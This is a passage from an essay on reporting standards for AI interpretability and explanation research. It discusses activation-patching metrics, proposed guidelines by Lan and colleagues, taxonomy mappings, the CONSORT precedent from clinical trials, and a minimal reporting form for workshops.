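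The problem is the measure of success. The study counted a component as important if patching it raised the probability of the word "urgent". But a language model also gives some probability to thousands of irrelevant words. Suppose patching a component changes the probabilities like this:

| Model's next word | Before patching | After patching |
|---|---|---|
| "Urgent" | 20% | 35% |
| "Non-urgent" | 20% | 45% |
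| Anything else | 60% | 20% |

The probability of "urgent" has risen by 15 points, but "non-urgent" is now more probable. The auditors therefore use the logit difference, here the logarithm of the ratio of the "urgent" probability to the "non-urgent" probability. It falls from 0 to about −0.25, so the component pushes the model away from the urgent label. The audit finds that several components that had looked important have little effect or the opposite effect. The auditors reject the study's central claim.

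This is a good reason to record the measure as well as the label "activation patching". It also exposes a weakness in another of Lan and colleagues' tools, which uses a language model to check whether a written explanation contains evidence for each of ten guidelines. In their demonstration, a circuit explanation met eight guidelines but didn't report results from several random seeds or explore ties when removing components. The tool checks whether a type of evidence is present and might miss flaws in that evidence, so the heart attack study could have passed the guideline on causal validation because it used patching.

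Lan and colleagues answer the objection that practical success is enough by arguing that someone still has to define success. A steering method that works on one benchmark may fail in a hospital if the benchmark left out difficult cases. To address the worry that standards would stifle research or be too hard to define, they propose only minimal guidelines, which the community could revise or remove. A study that couldn't follow a guideline would receive a higher estimate of uncertainty rather than fail automatically.

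They are less convincing in answering the objection that the field is too young and changes too fast. They argue that early drafts would reveal disagreements, and that general techniques such as activation patching will last. Patching may last, but they also list guidelines for sparse autoencoders, a method the DeepMind team has already changed its mind about, so guidelines for particular tools will need expiry dates.

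Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform has no active users yet. They hope to attract reviewers with public portfolios where people get credit for replications and small corrections, much as programmers do on GitHub. This would work only if employers valued such portfolios, and employers have little reason to until many researchers have one.

### Why authors don't fill in the forms

The same incentive problem affects every instrument described here. Suppose a record takes an author 40 minutes and saves each of ten later readers 15 minutes. The field saves 110 minutes overall, but the author only loses time. A careful record may even hurt her by making it easier for reviewers to notice that she ran no user tests.

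People who write surveys, by contrast, have an incentive to propose new taxonomies, because a new taxonomy counts as a contribution and a survey that applies an existing one must offer something else new. Speith knew of six papers from 2021 alone that presented taxonomies of explanation methods, and his proposed solution also included a new taxonomy.

Categories also fall behind new methods. Sarpong and Commey leave attribution for large language models as an open problem, partly because researchers haven't settled what counts as a feature. It could be part of a word, a sentence or a whole retrieved document. If a form has a single box for "number of features", researchers could count any of the three, and their answers wouldn't be comparable.

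Disciplines need different distinctions too. Speith suggests that a taxonomy based on types of explanation might serve philosophers and psychologists better, because they study how each type contributes to understanding. Medical researchers have built taxonomies for their own field, including one for computational pathology. A general category such as "image data" would be of little use to a pathologist whose data are all images.

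### Several taxonomies with a mapping

These differences support a pluralist approach, in which each group builds a taxonomy for its own purpose and publishes how it relates to the others. Speith argues that the field is too broad and complex for any single taxonomy to be useful in practice.

*A Taxonomy for Design and Evaluation of Prompt-Based Natural Language Explanations* (Nejadgholi, Omidyeganeh and colleagues, 2025) adapts Schwalbe and Finzel's merged taxonomy to explanations that people get by prompting a language model. It takes its evaluation criteria from a list of twelve properties by Nauta and colleagues. The paper describes most of its changes to the taxonomy, so a reader can work out what would happen to old labels.

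| Old category | What they did | What happens to an old label |
|---|---|---|
| Explanator | Renamed it "generation and presentation" | Software can convert it |
| Covariate complexity | Renamed it "comprehensibility" | Software can convert it, but may have to reverse the scale |
| Context | Split it into "personalization" and "actionability" | Someone has to reread the study |
| Locality | Dropped it, because they cover only local explanations | The mapping has to add "local" to every new record |
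| No equivalent | Added "translucence", meaning that an explanation admits its limits | Old records have no answer |

Matching categories by name would be risky. Nejadgholi and colleagues use "decision subject" for people whose data trained the model, but in ordinary English it would mean someone affected by a decision, such as a rejected loan applicant. Software that matched the words could group studies of rejected applicants with studies of people in the training data.

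Linking ten taxonomies directly to each other would take 45 mappings, whereas linking each one to a common core would take ten. Using several taxonomies therefore works much better if they share a small core. The core could hold facts that nearly everyone needs, such as who took part and what they did, and each discipline could add its own distinctions. I find this more realistic than a single complete taxonomy or a collection of unconnected ones.

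### What happened with clinical trials

Lan and colleagues cite precedents for shared guidelines, including MIAME, a minimum set of details to report for experiments on gene activity. CONSORT, a checklist and flow diagram for reporting randomised trials, is an especially well-studied example from medicine. Researchers and journal editors published it in 1996, and others have revised it several times, most recently in 2025. Many medical journals endorse it, but some only recommend it while others require authors to submit a completed checklist.

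In a 2012 review for Cochrane, an organisation that synthesises medical evidence, Turner and colleagues combined 50 evaluations covering more than 16,000 trials. Reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT were more complete on 25 of 27 measures, although only five of the differences were statistically significant. The largest was for allocation concealment, which prevents the person enrolling patients from knowing which treatment comes next. Reports in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to describe it adequately. But journals chose whether to endorse CONSORT, and those that did may already have had stricter editors.

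Reporting improved slowly across medicine. In *The Quality of Reports of Randomised Trials in 2000 and 2006*, Hopewell and colleagues (2010) found that the share of trials describing allocation concealment rose from 18% in 2000 to 25% in 2006. The first checklist was ten years old by then, and describing allocation concealment takes only a sentence or two.

CONSORT had advantages that an interpretability taxonomy lacks. Randomised trials have a similar design whatever the drug, and readers can easily see why the next treatment should be concealed, since a doctor who knows it could save it for healthier patients. Authors also mostly have to describe what they did rather than choose between disputed categories. An interpretability journal could copy this by asking authors for facts and leaving classification to trained coders.

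### A minimum for a journal or workshop

A workshop could start with seven entries, which most authors could complete from their notes. The examples continue the ward study, with invented results.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Who decides what | A nurse decides whether to call a doctor |
| What the explanation should allow | Noticing that an alert depends on a doubtful reading |
| Who took part and what they did | 40 ward nurses responded to 30 recorded alerts |
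| What they saw, when, and for how long | One full sample alert, shown for 30 seconds before any examination |
| What the researchers compared it with | The same alert without attributions |
| Results for each group | Correct decisions: 76% and 71%, standard deviation 12 points, 20 nurses each |
| Method, settings and software version | The name of the attribution method, its reference values and its release number |

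Authors whose studies had no participants would enter "no people" and describe their test instead. Authors who study a model's internals would also fill in the extra fields for that work. The answers should not affect acceptance, or authors will be tempted to describe a small test on colleagues as a study of users.

Somebody should check a sample of the completed forms. If a workshop accepts 60 papers, checking 12 of them at 15 minutes each would take three hours. If the checkers often disagree with the authors on one entry, its instructions probably need rewriting. The workshop could make the form optional in its first year, fix the entries that cause the most disagreement, and then require it.

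Coders would then add categories such as the evaluation level, and these need version control. Each category should have a permanent identifier that nobody reuses, even after the category is retired. Each definition should have a date, and every record should name the version of the taxonomy that the coder used. Otherwise, a reader in 2030 couldn't tell whether a "global" label applied in 2027 included explanations of groups.

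An "other" category lets coders record a new kind of explanation without forcing it into an existing category, but a committee has to review it regularly. Suppose coders label nine of the 60 papers "other" for the form of explanation, and six of these describe a conversation with a chatbot. The committee could add "dialogue" in the next version and relabel those six, leaving the other three until similar cases appear. One release a year would probably be enough. An analyst halfway through coding 300 papers needs stable definitions, although Lan and colleagues prefer guidelines that change as soon as the evidence does.

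Each release should include a mapping from the previous one. If version 1 divides scope into "one case" and "more than one case", and version 2 splits the second into "a group" and "all cases", software can convert every "one case" label, but someone has to reread each study labelled "more than one case" to choose between the new categories. Until then, the old label should remain valid as a broader term, and analysts can compare old and new studies by merging the two new categories.
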